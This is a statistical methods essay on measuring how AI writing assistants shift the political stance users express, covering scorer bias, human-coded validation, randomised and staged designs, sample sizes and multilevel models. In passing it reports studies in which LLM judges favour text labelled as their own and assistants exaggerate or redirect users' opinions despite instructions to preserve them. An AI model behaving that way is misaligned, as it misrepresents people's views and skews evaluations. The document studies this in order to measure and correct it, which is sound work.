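Researchers who use a language model to score stance should remove any mention of authorship from the texts. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models gave higher scores to items labelled as their own work and lower scores to items labelled as another's, whatever the real source. Removing labels may not fully blind the scorer, though, because it can still use the text's style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using only features of style usually distinguished AI-written from human text with over 90 per cent accuracy. As the title indicates, AI-edited text is less uniform in style, so the risk is probably greater for text the AI drafted from scratch.

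### Texts matched on stance but not on style

Suppose a scorer rates polished prose 3 points higher than rough prose expressing the same stance, on a scale from 0 to 100. An assistant that polishes everything and changes no one's position will appear to move its users 3 points in favour. If it also moves their positions 2 points in favour, the measured shift will be 5 points.

Pairs of texts that take the same position in different styles can reveal how much of the scorer's error comes from style. Researchers start with unaided texts from both sides of each topic and ask an editor or a model to polish them without changing the position. Coders then compare the two versions and discard any pair in which the position moved. The scorer rates the remaining texts one at a time and in random order. Any average difference between the polished and rough versions is the scorer's response to style.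 Here that difference is 3 points, and subtracting it from the measured 5 points leaves 2.

Subtracting the style difference adds uncertainty. If the standard error is 0.5 for the measured shift and 0.8 for the style difference, the corrected shift has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.8²) = 0.94, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.8. A few dozen pairs will rarely be enough for a precise estimate of the corrected shift.

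Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, used such a design to test AI reviewers of scientific papers. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference submissions in a more confident and a less confident style, under rules that required the content to stay the same. The less confident versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, and the more confident ones had 0.8. The team checked the rewrites for similar meaning, shared vocabulary and factual consistency. Across all the rewriting styles, between 57 and 80 per cent of aligned sentences were identical to the originals. The AI reviewers systematically favoured the more confident versions.

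This method needs one change for political texts. Cautious wording doesn't change the evidence in a scientific paper, but it arguably weakens the position an opinion piece takes, as when "the council should build the bike lane" becomes "perhaps the council should build the bike lane". Pairs for a stance test should therefore keep the same hedges and vary grammar, vocabulary and sentence structure.

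Reporting the style difference separately for texts in favour and against is also useful, because a scorer might rate polished prose as more extreme, 3 points higher on one side and 3 points lower on the other. The average difference would then be zero, even though the assistant would seem to exaggerate everybody's opinion. The biases Dubreuil found varied by topic, so one correction for all topics may be wrong for most of them.

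### Regression to the mean

Random error can also distort the pattern of individual shifts. Imagine that the true stances of a set of texts have a standard deviation of 20 points and that scoring errors have one of 10. The reliability of a score is 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. Now let the assistant return every text unchanged, and let different readers score the "original" and the "rewrite". The errors are independent, so the regression of the second score on the first has slope

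covariance / variance = 400 / 500 = 0.8.

If the population averages 50, a text that first scored 90 will score 82 on average the second time. Texts with extreme first scores tend to be those whose errors moved them away from the average, and the new errors will not tend to go the same way. An assistant that pulled everyone a fifth of the way to the middle would produce the same result.

Röttger's team found that AI raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs seemed unusually unconfident, and by 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. Regression to the mean could explain part of this difference, but it cannot easily explain all of it, because the standard deviation of perceived confidence also fell, from 24.1 to 20.5. Random error alone would leave the second set of scores as spread out as the first.

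The average shift is reliable as long as researchers do not select texts by their first score. Tsirtsis's team kept only originals that the ensemble had classified correctly. A mildly supportive post stayed in the sample if the ensemble scored it too high but could drop out if the ensemble scored it too low, so the scores of the remaining originals are somewhat too far from the middle. In a balanced sample, the errors on the supportive and opposing sides should roughly cancel, unless the ensemble is less accurate on one side. The effect is probably smaller than with readers, because a classifier will tend to repeat its error on a lightly edited text.

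A second independent score of the original removes the problem. Call the two scores of the original x₁ and x₂ and the score of the rewrite y. The assistant's true slope m is then

m = cov(y, x₂) / cov(x₁, x₂).

Independent errors drop out of both covariances, and for the unchanged texts the formula gives 400 / 400 = 1, as it should. A study with ten readers per text can split them into two panels of five to get both scores of the original without collecting more ratings.

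Researchers can also include a placebo by giving new readers some unchanged originals in place of rewrites. If the placebo slope is 0.8 and the slope for real rewrites is 0.64, the assistant's own m is 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8. The placebo shift should be close to zero, and if it is not, the procedure has a fault. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so its placebo has to be a paraphrase that coders have checked for stance.

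### Repeated ratings from one model

Running the same language model again to get the second score adds little information, as Zhang and Martinez (2026) show in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They collected 52,500 judgements from seven open-weight models, with ten ratings per item under each of three prompts. On the benchmark's balanced half, the intraclass correlation between ratings of the same item lay between 0.50 and 0.93. By the same formula as for interviewers, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Across all the settings tested, even an unlimited number of ratings would be equivalent to at most 3.13.

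The models judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, and the largest had 32 billion parameters, so the figures could differ for stance and for stronger models. But it seems generally true that a text that misleads a model once is likely to mislead it again.

Labels can be consistent across repeated runs and still change with the set-up. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, three times each. The designs asked the two questions together or separately, presented tweets singly or in batches of six, and did or did not request a confidence score. Median agreement, measured by Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.91 between runs of the same design but 0.76 between designs. Estimates of the share of hate speech in the same tweets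 ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 per cent. Once task design and model choice were counted, the variance of the estimated share was 110.6 times what sampling alone would produce for hate speech and 76.7 times for offensive language. The corresponding factors for five versions of the human coding task were 13 to 15.

Reiter's team did not vary the wording of definitions and instructions. Wording may matter less than structure. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites a test by Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer in which 100 very different phrasings of the instructions around a rating task hardly changed the correlations between measurements. But correlations are a weak test here, because a phrasing that raised the ratings of only the AI texts by 3 points would barely lower the correlations.

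Much of this instability cancels out when the shift is calculated, if the same model scores both conditions with the same task design. Reiter and colleagues add that the design must affect all groups equally, which has to be tested. A sensible plan is to fix one design in advance, score assisted and unaided texts mixed in random order, then repeat the scoring with other designs and at least one other model. The results should include the spread of the estimated shifts across these runs, because the scores in both conditions can change a lot without changing the difference between them.

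### Validation with a human-coded subsample

Matched pairs test a scorer on texts made for the purpose. To test it on the study's own texts, researchers need human codes for some texts from both conditions. They draw random subsamples of assisted and unaided texts with known selection probabilities, mix them, and hide which condition each text came from. Coders then score the texts under written rules. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, define the true label of a subjective item as the one the coding protocol would assign. This definition is workable for stance if the rules settle matters such as whether hedging counts.

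The study should then report the scorer's errors separately for each condition. For numerical scores, it should give the average gap between machine and human scores. For labels, it should give the share of texts in favour that the scorer recognised correctly, and the same share for texts against. These shares are less precise than they look. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 88 per cent of 30 relevant texts. The textbook interval runs from 76 to almost 100 per cent, while the more accurate Wilson interval runs from 72 to 96. With only 30 texts behind each share, a study could easily miss a sizeable difference between conditions. If writers contribute several texts each, the interval must also account for the grouping of texts by writer.

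The same codes supply the correction. For each condition,

corrected mean = mean machine score of all texts + mean of (human − machine) in the coded texts.

This is the simplest case of two methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, which *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises. It works even if the machine's errors are large or systematic, as long as the coded texts are a random sample. If some texts were more likely to be selected than others, each difference is weighted by the inverse of its text's chance of selection.

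Suppose a study has 5,000 texts per condition, each by a different writer, and the machine scores average 58.0 for assisted and 53.0 for unaided text. Coders score 400 from each condition. The machine exceeds them by 3.2 points on assisted text and by 0.2 on unaided text, so the corrected means are 54.8 and 52.8 and the shift falls from 5.0 to 2.0. Let stance scores have a standard deviation of 25 and the gaps between human and machine one of 10. The variance of each corrected mean is then

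25²/5,000 + 10² × (1/400 − 1/5,000) = 0.355,

and the shift has a standard error of √(2 × 0.355) = 0.84. For comparison, the table assumes that the human codes alone happen to give the same 2.0.

| Estimate | Shift | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine scores alone | 5.0 | 4.0 to 6.0 |
| Human codes alone | 2.0 | −1.5 to 5.5 |
| Machine scores with correction | 2.0 | 0.3 to 3.7 |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and does not contain the corrected estimate. The corrected interval is about half as wide as the one based on human codes alone, because the machine scores still provide information about the other 9,200 texts.

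One shortcut is to replace machine scores with human codes where those exist and keep the other machine scores. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that this can leave bias from the machine's errors. Here it would replace only 8 per cent of the scores and leave about 2.8 of the 3 points of false shift. Zhang and Martinez offer a model that can estimate error rates without any human codes, but their version for treatment effects assumes that the error rates are the same with and without the treatment, which is in doubt for a writing assistant.

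Human coders also make mistakes. Chew and Williams deal with this by having an expert adjudicate a random sample of the coded texts, more often where two coders disagree but sometimes where they agree. In their simulations, the resulting intervals kept their stated coverage, and the estimates had 10 to 17 per cent less error than estimates from the adjudicated texts alone. Adjudicating some agreements is essential here because two coders who are both swayed by polished prose will agree. Experts can be swayed too, so the matched pairs should go to them as well as to the machine.

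## Assigning users at random to write with and without the assistant

If researchers assign the assistant at random, the people who write with it and the people who write alone start with the same opinions on average. If their texts then differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from the assistant or from something else the researchers did differently in the two groups.

Researchers who study interviewers seldom achieve Mahalanobis's full interpenetrated design, in which each interviewer gets a random subsample of the same population. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues consider it infeasible in practice, because interviewers work in particular areas and even those in call centres work limited shifts. Software doesn't have these constraints, and a web page can assign each visitor at random to one of several assistants at no extra cost. An experiment on writing can therefore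 come closer to this design than most surveys do.

### From interviewers to assistants

The researchers begin by drawing all their users from one population. A company can sample its active accounts, and outsiders can recruit a panel. The researchers also ask each user how much they agree with the propositions in the study. These answers make the final estimate more precise, but users have to give them before using the assistant, because using it might change their answers.

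Researchers then assign topics at random. If users pick a topic after learning that they have an assistant, they may take on subjects they would otherwise avoid, and the groups will then differ in what they write about. If a study should reflect the topics people choose for themselves, users can pick a topic before learning whether they will have the assistant.

Each user then gets a condition at random. One condition is always writing without an assistant. The others can be rival products, successive versions of one product, or a single model under different system prompts. Crossing two models with two system prompts gives four assisted conditions, and every assisted text helps to estimate the effects of both the model and the prompt. The unaided writers should get the same page, instructions, word limit and payment as everyone else.

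If users read and answer one another, it is better to randomise whole groups than individuals. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 Americans into discussion groups of five and gave each group either no AI or one of four AI tools. They report that the tools lowered the quality of later conversation even among people in the thread who did not use them. If they had randomised individuals, some of that effect would have reached the control users and made the AI's influence look smaller. Randomising groups reduces precision, because members of a group influence each other. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1 in groups of five, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, so the study needs 40 per cent more people to reach the same precision.

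The software should save what the user typed, every suggestion the assistant made, what the user rejected or edited, and the final text. One of Møller's tools offered replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. Users chose an agreeing reply 48.6 per cent of the time and a disagreeing one 21.4 per cent. From the posted comments alone, a researcher could not tell whether the assistant had mostly offered agreeing replies or users had preferred them. Keeping drafts is feasible on a large scale. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) randomised AI feedback across 34,340 arXiv preprints and tracked the revisions through arXiv's version histories.

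A sound random assignment can still fail later. *The anchoring method* lists the ways this happens with interviewers. Some get more refusals than others, daytime staff reach more people without jobs, and experienced interviewers get the difficult respondents. In a writing study, unequal refusal is the most likely of these problems, because writing without the assistant is more work and more people in that group will give up.

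Suppose the unaided group would average 50 on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour), and the assistant adds 2 points. A fifth of the unaided group quits, and the quitters would have averaged 40. The remaining unaided writers average 52.5 and the full assisted group averages 52, so the estimated shift is −0.5 instead of 2. Asking users to commit to the task before they learn their condition reduces the risk of bias from uneven drop-out, and the drop-out rate in each condition belongs in the results.

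Some people in the unaided group will use a chatbot in another window. If a fifth of the group does, and the chatbot shifts their texts as much as the assistant under study would, the measured shift will be a fifth smaller than the true one. Blocking the paste function and recording keystrokes should prevent or detect most of this use.

### Why some users must write alone

Suppose texts written without an assistant average 50, and texts written with assistants A, B and C average 54, 55 and 56, so the assistants shift expressed opinion by 4, 5 and 6 points. The average shift, 5 points, is the common shift, the part of the directional shift that the three assistants share.

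Without the unaided group, the researchers would have only the figures 54, 55 and 56. Write the mean for assistant j as

mean_j = μ + c + d_j,

where μ is the unaided mean, c is the common shift and d_j is what is peculiar to assistant j, with the d's adding up to zero. Subtracting one assistant's mean from another's removes both μ and c. The researchers would learn that A and C are two points apart, with B in between, and would have no sign that all three lie well above 50. More users would not help, and neither would more assistants, since a thousand of them would still give only the sum μ + c.

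The intraclass correlation, the standard survey statistic, would be misleadingly low here. The three means have a variance of 1. If texts by different people using the same assistant have a standard deviation of 25, the intraclass correlation is 1 / (1 + 625) = 0.0016, far below the 0.05 under which no action is needed according to Ackermann-Piek's guideline.

The common shift also depends on which assistants the study includes. Adding a fourth assistant whose texts average 50 would lower it from 5 to 3.75, so the figure means little without a list of the assistants.

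Survey researchers have the same difficulty with a bias that all interviewers share, and one way to detect it is to remove the interviewer. Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) describes an experiment with 3,003 members of a panel who normally took surveys online. They were randomly assigned to answer 60 questions by telephone or on the web. On the phone, 62 per cent said they were very satisfied with their family life, against 44 per cent on the web. On the phone, 19 per cent said they had a very unfavourable opinion of Hillary Clinton, against 27 per cent on the web. If people answer more positively to every interviewer alike, comparing interviewers would not reveal these gaps.

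The gaps averaged 5.5 points over the 60 questions, but that average is probably somewhat inflated. For each question, Pew used either the gap on a commonly reported answer or the largest gap on any answer, whichever was larger, and ignored its sign. Sampling noise alone would therefore give an average above zero. A study of writing assistants should choose its measure in advance and keep the sign.

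The direction of an effect can also differ between groups of people. Among white respondents, 50 per cent said on the phone that black people face a lot of discrimination, against 37 per cent on the web. Among black respondents, 71 per cent said so on the phone and 86 per cent on the web. This is a good reason to record users' characteristics at the start.

Polls of the same election can likewise agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction, for example if one party's supporters avoid all pollsters. *Survey Statistics* (2026) revisits an analysis by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman of 4,221 polls from 608 American state-level elections. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most reported margins of error imply, and the error shared by polls of the same election averaged about 2 points.

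One of those polls, from Tennessee in 2012, had 609 respondents, which gives a sampling standard error of about 2 points. Averaging ten polls of that size would cut the sampling error to 0.6 points but would not reduce the error the polls share. Pollsters discover that shared error when officials count the votes. Researchers will never get an equivalent count of what an assistant's users would have written alone, so they have to collect that benchmark themselves.

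### One text per person or two

In a between-user design like Møller's, each person writes either with or without the assistant, never both. Unaided writers never see the assistant, so it cannot directly influence their texts. But people's opinions differ a great deal, and all of that variation adds noise to the comparison.

In a within-user design, each person writes both with and without the assistant, so stable differences between people cancel out. However, the first text can affect the second. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* summarises two experiments with 2,582 participants. After writing with a deliberately slanted assistant, participants expressed attitudes closer to the assistant's position. Someone who writes with the assistant first may therefore carry its slant into the text they write without it.

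Randomising the order solves only half of the problem. Let τ be the true shift, π the change from a first text to a second that would happen anyway, through practice or tiredness, and λ the carry-over from the assistant into a later unaided text. The average difference between assisted and unaided text is then

- τ + π for people who write unaided first
- τ − π − λ for people who write with the assistant first.

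The average of the estimates from the two orders is τ − λ/2. With τ = 4, π = 1 and λ = 2, the two orders give 5 and 1, and their average is 3 instead of 4. The practice effect cancels, but half of the carry-over remains. Users' first texts alone still give an unbiased estimate, because comparing them is a between-user experiment. If they show a larger shift than the full data, carry-over is a likely reason.

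If everyone writes unaided first, there is no carry-over λ from the assistant, but the assistant's effect τ can't be separated from the period effect π. Giving each person a different topic for each text should weaken the carry-over. However, it also loses much of the precision gained by comparing each person with themselves, because a person's stance on one topic is often a poor guide to their stance on another.

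### Releasing the assistant in stages

A company that plans to give everyone an assistant can randomise who gets it first, and the users still waiting serve as the unaided group. If it releases the assistant country by country instead, researchers can subtract the change in opinions in the countries still waiting from the change in the countries that have the assistant, a method called difference-in-differences. They have to assume that opinions in both groups of countries would have moved in parallel without the assistant.

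Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, compared petitions written with and without access to an AI tool on Change.org. In October 2023 the site gave the tool to all users in the United States, Britain and Canada, eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. Access added about 54 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long, and raised its reading level by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more alike. The team estimates that the tool generated over half of the petitions in the countries that had it, so using the tool presumably had a larger effect than just having access to it.

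These are changes of style. The design would be riskier for measuring stance, because opinions respond to news and the news differs by country. Australia held a referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament on 14 October 2023, twelve days into the eleven-week period. If the referendum changed what Australians petitioned for, the calculation would wrongly attribute the opposite change to the assistant in the other three countries.

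Change.org probably has better evidence, because it ran an A/B test for 26 weeks before the full release, and A/B tests normally assign users at random. Corpus's team had to exclude those weeks because outsiders cannot tell which users had the tool.

The team also followed people who wrote two petitions, and their results illustrate the order effects described above. People who gained access to the tool between petitions made the second one 39 per cent longer. But people who had no access either time also made their second petition 6 per cent longer, so the increase attributable to the tool is about 31 per cent (1.394 / 1.061 = 1.31).

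The results for readers' comments are harder to interpret. From the first petition to the second, the odds of getting a comment within 30 days fell by 25 per cent among people who gained access in between, 17.5 per cent among people who never had access, and 34 per cent among people who had it both times. The three intervals overlap. This looks more like an effect of writing a second petition than an effect of AI, though Corpus and colleagues take the 25 per cent fall as a sign that AI access goes with worse outcomes.

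A staged release stops providing a comparison once everyone has the assistant. By early 2026, some visitors to Change.org's home page could no longer choose to start a petition without AI. A company that wants to keep measuring can withhold the assistant from a small random share of its users. If it has a million users and withholds the assistant from one per cent, the 10,000 people without it are enough to detect a difference of about 0.7 points between them and everyone else, given a standard deviation of 25.

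### The nearest large study

No experiment so far matches this design exactly, but one by Röttger and colleagues, with 1,501 writers and 10,017 blinded readers, comes close. Each writer wrote about three political propositions drawn at random from a pool of 100. For each proposition, they wrote their own paragraph, then edited an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion, and finally chose between the two.

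Each writer worked once with each of three models and once with each type of input (an agreement rating, bullet points or the full paragraph), and the team paired models with inputs at random. Any comparison between models is therefore between texts by the same people. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. The writers took part in June and July 2025, and newer assistants may behave differently.

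Writers edited the AI's paragraphs in 23 per cent of cases and strictly preferred them to their own in 63 per cent. The AI's paragraphs made the writers seem more extreme by an average of 4.5 points out of 100 (4.3 in the version of the paper titled *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*). Readers also found the AI text about 9 points clearer and about 23 points more informative.

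The three models had very similar effects. Each changed readers' impressions by an average of more than 8 points across 20 rating scales, and the three averages were within 0.2 points of one another. No two models shifted impressions significantly in opposite directions on any scale. Comparing the models only with one another would have shown differences on some scales but not most of the change, which is visible only in comparison with the writers' own paragraphs.

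The writers worked unaided first, so the AI's version could not influence their own paragraphs, but the order could still have affected their editing. People who have just put a view into words should notice more easily where the AI's version differs from it than people who start with a suggestion on the screen, though they may also be tired of the topic. In everyday use, many people read the assistant's arguments before working out their own, so the shift could well be larger than in this study.

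The main analysis leaves out cases in which writers strictly preferred their own paragraph. This is defensible because every AI paragraph has a partner by the same writer, so the team could drop both. The same exclusion would be a serious mistake in a between-user experiment, because researchers could drop the assisted users who disliked their text but could not identify the matching people in the unaided group. Exclusions in such an experiment have to depend on something the treatment cannot have changed. The experiment with preprints met this condition by keeping only papers that still had a single version when the feedback went out.

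The team compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and the impressions were less accurate for the AI-assisted text. This counts against the objection that the AI may simply express people's opinions better than they can, though 52 per cent of the writers who preferred the AI's text gave that as a reason.

The main text reports how much more extreme the writers seemed but not whether they seemed further to the left or right, which is the most important result for anyone interested in a directional shift. Anyone could calculate this from the data the team has released, because the readers rated each writer's stance and the propositions are balanced between left and right.

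Röttger's team then tested warnings as a remedy. In late 2025, 669 new writers saw either no warning or one of three, such as a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no significant effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it. But each group had only 154 to 185 writers, so the study could easily have missed a change of five percentage points.

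A further experiment that ended in January 2026 gave 769 writers three versions of the assistant in random order. The models worked from bullet points, which had produced the most exaggeration before. With no remedy, AI made the writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce this effect (p = 0.08). According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested also changed the direction of posts when told to preserve the meaning.

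The other remedy, reranking, reduced the exaggeration to 3.4 points. The assistant wrote several candidate paragraphs, and a fine-tuned model predicted where readers would place each one on the stance scale. A second model made the same prediction for the writer's own paragraph, using only the bullet points. The system then chose the candidate whose predicted extremity was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph. However, the share of writers who strictly preferred the AI text fell from 58.9 to 48.8 per cent, probably because the chosen paragraphs also seemed less confident and less clear.

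Reranking in this form would not correct a directional shift, because it compares distances from the midpoint:

δ = |candidate − 50| − |own text − 50|.

For a writer at 70, a candidate at 30 gives δ = 0, a perfect match, even though it is on the opposite side. Using the plain difference between the candidate and the writer's own text instead would target the directional shift itself, and the same experiment could test whether that works.

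### How many writers a study needs

Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 2 points with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and stance scores have a standard deviation of 25. With separate groups, each needs

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ² = 2 × 625 × 7.85 / 4 ≈ 2,450 users,

where Δ is the shift, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent test and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance.

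If each person writes one text with the assistant and one without, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between a person's two texts. With r = 0.7, the study needs about 735 pairs of texts (0.3 × 2,450).

Adjusting for the baseline rating reduces the number of people a between-user study needs, with no risk of carry-over. If the rating correlates at 0.7 with the stance of the final text, the adjustment removes 0.7², or 49 per cent, of the variance, so the study needs about half as many people.

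| Design | Users needed to detect a 2-point shift |
|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 2,450 per group |
| Two separate groups, adjusted for a baseline rating | 1,250 per group |
| Both texts from each person, r = 0.5 | 1,225 |
| Both texts from each person, r = 0.7 | 735 |
| Two separate groups, where only a quarter of those offered the assistant use it | 39,000 per group |

The last row assumes that the researchers offer the assistant but don't require anyone to use it. If a quarter of users accept, a 2-point effect of use becomes a 0.5-point difference between the groups, and detecting it requires 16 times as many people. Take-up in Møller's experiment ranged from 64 to 94 per cent, but those participants had signed up for a study, and ordinary users of a platform may be much less interested.

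Comparing an assistant with unaided writing takes relatively few users. In the example with averages of 50, 54, 55 and 56, about 390 users per group are enough to detect the 5-point difference between unaided text and assistant B. Detecting the 1-point difference between assistants A and B takes about 9,800 per group.

When several assistants share one unaided group, that group should be larger than the others because every comparison uses it. With three assistants, it is most efficient to make the unaided group √3 times as large as each assistant's group. Detecting a 2-point shift for each assistant then requires about 1,935 users per assistant and 3,350 unaided users, roughly 650 fewer in total than with four equal groups.

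By the same formulas, Röttger's 4,503 pairs would be enough to detect a signed shift of about 0.8 points, assuming that the standard deviation of 25 and the correlation of 0.7 hold there and that the pairs are independent. They are not quite independent, because each writer contributed three pairs. The calculation also applies only to those 100 propositions. An assistant may shift opinions more on some topics than on others, and recruiting more writers does not reduce the uncertainty about topics the study left out.

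## Fitting a multilevel model to the results

The texts from a writing experiment are not independent, because two texts by the same person resemble each other, as do two texts on the same topic or two scores from the same rater. An ordinary regression treats them as independent, so its standard error is usually too small. A multilevel model estimates a separate variance for each kind of group, and can also estimate how much the shift differs between users, topics and assistants.

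### From interviewers to crossed groups

*Modeling Interviewer Effects with Multilevel Models* (Hox, 1992) adds explanatory variables to Kish's equation, answer = μ + b + e. Its example is a field experiment in which 20 interviewers questioned 515 people, some face to face and some by telephone. The outcome is the pace of the interview in questions per minute. The variance was 0.11 between interviewers and 0.68 between respondents, so the intraclass correlation was 0.11 / 0.79 = 0.14.

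Hox then added the respondents' age and loneliness, and whether the interview was by telephone. Interviews with older and lonelier people took longer, and telephone interviews were shorter. The interviewer variance fell to 0.08, which suggests that some of the apparent interviewer effect came from differences in who was interviewed and whether it was by telephone.

The telephone sped up some interviewers more than others. Hox therefore gave each interviewer a separate telephone effect, called a random slope, drawn from a distribution whose variance the model estimates. A writing study can likewise give each user a separate assistant effect, so that one user's texts can shift by 10 points and another's not at all.

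Each of Hox's respondents had only one interviewer. In a writing study, each user may write on several topics and each topic has many writers, so users and topics are crossed. Surveys have the same structure when an interviewer works in several areas and an area has several interviewers. For this case Zins and Burgard (2020), in *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*, use a model that in simplified notation is

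answer = μ + area + interviewer + (area × interviewer) + e.

The third effect is for answers that one interviewer collects in one area, which may be more alike than the two separate effects imply.

A model can separate the effects of areas from those of interviewers only if the two overlap. Zins and Burgard simulated the patterns of overlap in one round of the European Social Survey, where the average number of areas per interviewer ranged from 1.4 in Germany to 17.4 in Albania. For every country they considered, a model without the third effect estimated the area and interviewer variances with fairly little bias. A writing experiment can have more overlap, because software can assign every assistant to every topic.

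### The model for a writing assistant

Let A be 1 for a text written with an assistant and 0 for an unaided one. The stance score of a text is then

y = μ + u + t + w + g + A(c + d + s + v + p) + e.

The terms before the bracket describe unaided writing, and those inside it describe what the assistant adds.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | Average stance of unaided text |
| u | How far this user's unaided texts differ from the average on all topics |
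| t | How far unaided texts on this topic differ from the average |
| w | This user's particular opinion on this topic |
| g | How high or low this rater scores every text |
| c | Common shift of assisted text |
| d | This assistant's deviation from the common shift |
| s | This user's deviation from the average shift |
| v | This topic's deviation from the average shift |
| p | This prompt's deviation from the average shift |
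| e | Everything else, including scoring error |

Each of these effects can be fixed or random. The model estimates each fixed effect separately, but treats random effects as draws from a distribution whose spread it estimates. User effects are nearly always random, because a study samples users to learn about other users. Prompt effects can be random if the prompts are a sample of what people type. If the product has only an "improve" button and a "draft" button, it is better to give each a fixed effect.

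The term w is often large, since a person who is conservative about guns may be liberal about nuclear energy. If each user writes about the same topic with and without the assistant, subtracting one score from the other removes μ, u, t and w. If the same raters score both texts, it also removes g, leaving only the shift and the noise.

Raters may also differ in how they respond to AI prose. The model can include a random slope for each rater, but no regression can separate the raters' average response from c. Separating them requires pairs of texts that express the same stance in different styles.

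Hox warns that a model with many random slopes can give unstable estimates, and recommends adding slopes one at a time and keeping only those whose variance is significant. This is reasonable for most terms but risky for v, because a small study can easily fail to detect real variation between topics. If the analyst drops v as a result, the standard error of the average shift will be too small.

### One assistant, or a few

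With only one deployed assistant, c and d cannot be estimated separately, and the data contain no information about the variance of d. The model therefore includes the assistant as a single fixed effect, b = c + d, which is its own directional shift. The estimate applies only to that assistant and cannot show how much another would differ.

A study of several assistants can estimate the variance of d, but imprecisely. The three assistants in the earlier example shift stance by 4, 5 and 6 points, which gives a standard deviation of 1. If the study measured those shifts without error, and the assistants are independent draws from a population whose shifts are normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the population's standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 6.3.

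| Number of assistants | 95 per cent interval for the population's standard deviation, if the observed one is 1 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.8 to 1.3 |

The 95 per cent interval for the average shift across assistants in general runs from 2.5 to 7.5, and the interval for a fourth assistant from the same population runs from about 0 to 10. Even these intervals are too narrow, because companies train their models on overlapping data, and several models from one company are hardly independent draws. A study that compares three or four named products should usually give each a fixed effect and make no claims about other products.

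Random effects do have one advantage, called partial pooling. The model moves each assistant's estimate towards the average of all the assistants, and moves it further if the estimate is noisy:

pooled shift = average + k × (own estimate − average), where k = σ_d² / (σ_d² + SE²).

Here σ_d is the standard deviation of the assistants' true shifts and SE is the standard error of one assistant's estimate. With σ_d = 3 and SE = 1, k is 0.9 and the estimates hardly change. With σ_d = 0.5 and the same SE, k is 0.2 and the estimates of 4, 5 and 6 become 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2.

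k depends on σ_d, which is hard to estimate well from only a few assistants. Suppose the shifts of 4, 5 and 6 each have a standard error of 1. Their observed variance is 1, which is what noise alone would produce on average, so the usual estimate of σ_d² is 1 − 1 = 0. Then k is 0 and the model's estimate is 5.0 for all three assistants, as if their shifts were known to be identical.

A Bayesian model avoids this by combining the data with a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data. A weakly informative prior rules out only absurd values, such as a typical difference of 30 points between assistants. One choice for σ_d is half a bell curve starting at zero with a scale of 2 points, which puts 95 per cent of the probability below 3.9. The pooled shifts are then 4.6, 5.0 and 5.4, and the average estimate of σ_d is 1.1. With a scale of 5 points, the shifts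 are 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5, but the estimate of σ_d rises to 1.7. The choice of prior therefore barely changes the estimated shifts of the three products but strongly affects the estimated spread of the population.

### Nine models editing posts on 13 topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted a small multilevel model to the results of their editing experiment. They tested nine language models, two each from the Llama, GPT, Gemma and Qwen families and one from the Ministral family. All but OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna have downloadable weights. They asked the models to improve tweets on six topics and to turn single-sentence arguments from the web into posts on eight topics. Abortion is in both sets, so there are 13 topics in all.

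The system prompt instructed the models to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". For the tweets, the request had three wordings, which asked the model to improve the post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version. Each model responded to each wording five times, producing 15 rewrites of each tweet. With up to 400 tweets on a topic, a model could produce 6,000 rewrites.

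The team scored originals and rewrites with its ensemble of classifiers, took the difference as the shift, and fitted

shift = intercept + original side + text + request wording + noise.

The intercept is the average shift. The side the original text takes, in favour or against, is a fixed effect, while the text and the wording are random effects. The text effect matters because 15 rewrites of one tweet are much less informative than single rewrites of 15 tweets. For example, if the shifts in the 15 rewrites of one tweet correlate at 0.5, those rewrites are equivalent to 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.5) = 1.9 independent ones.

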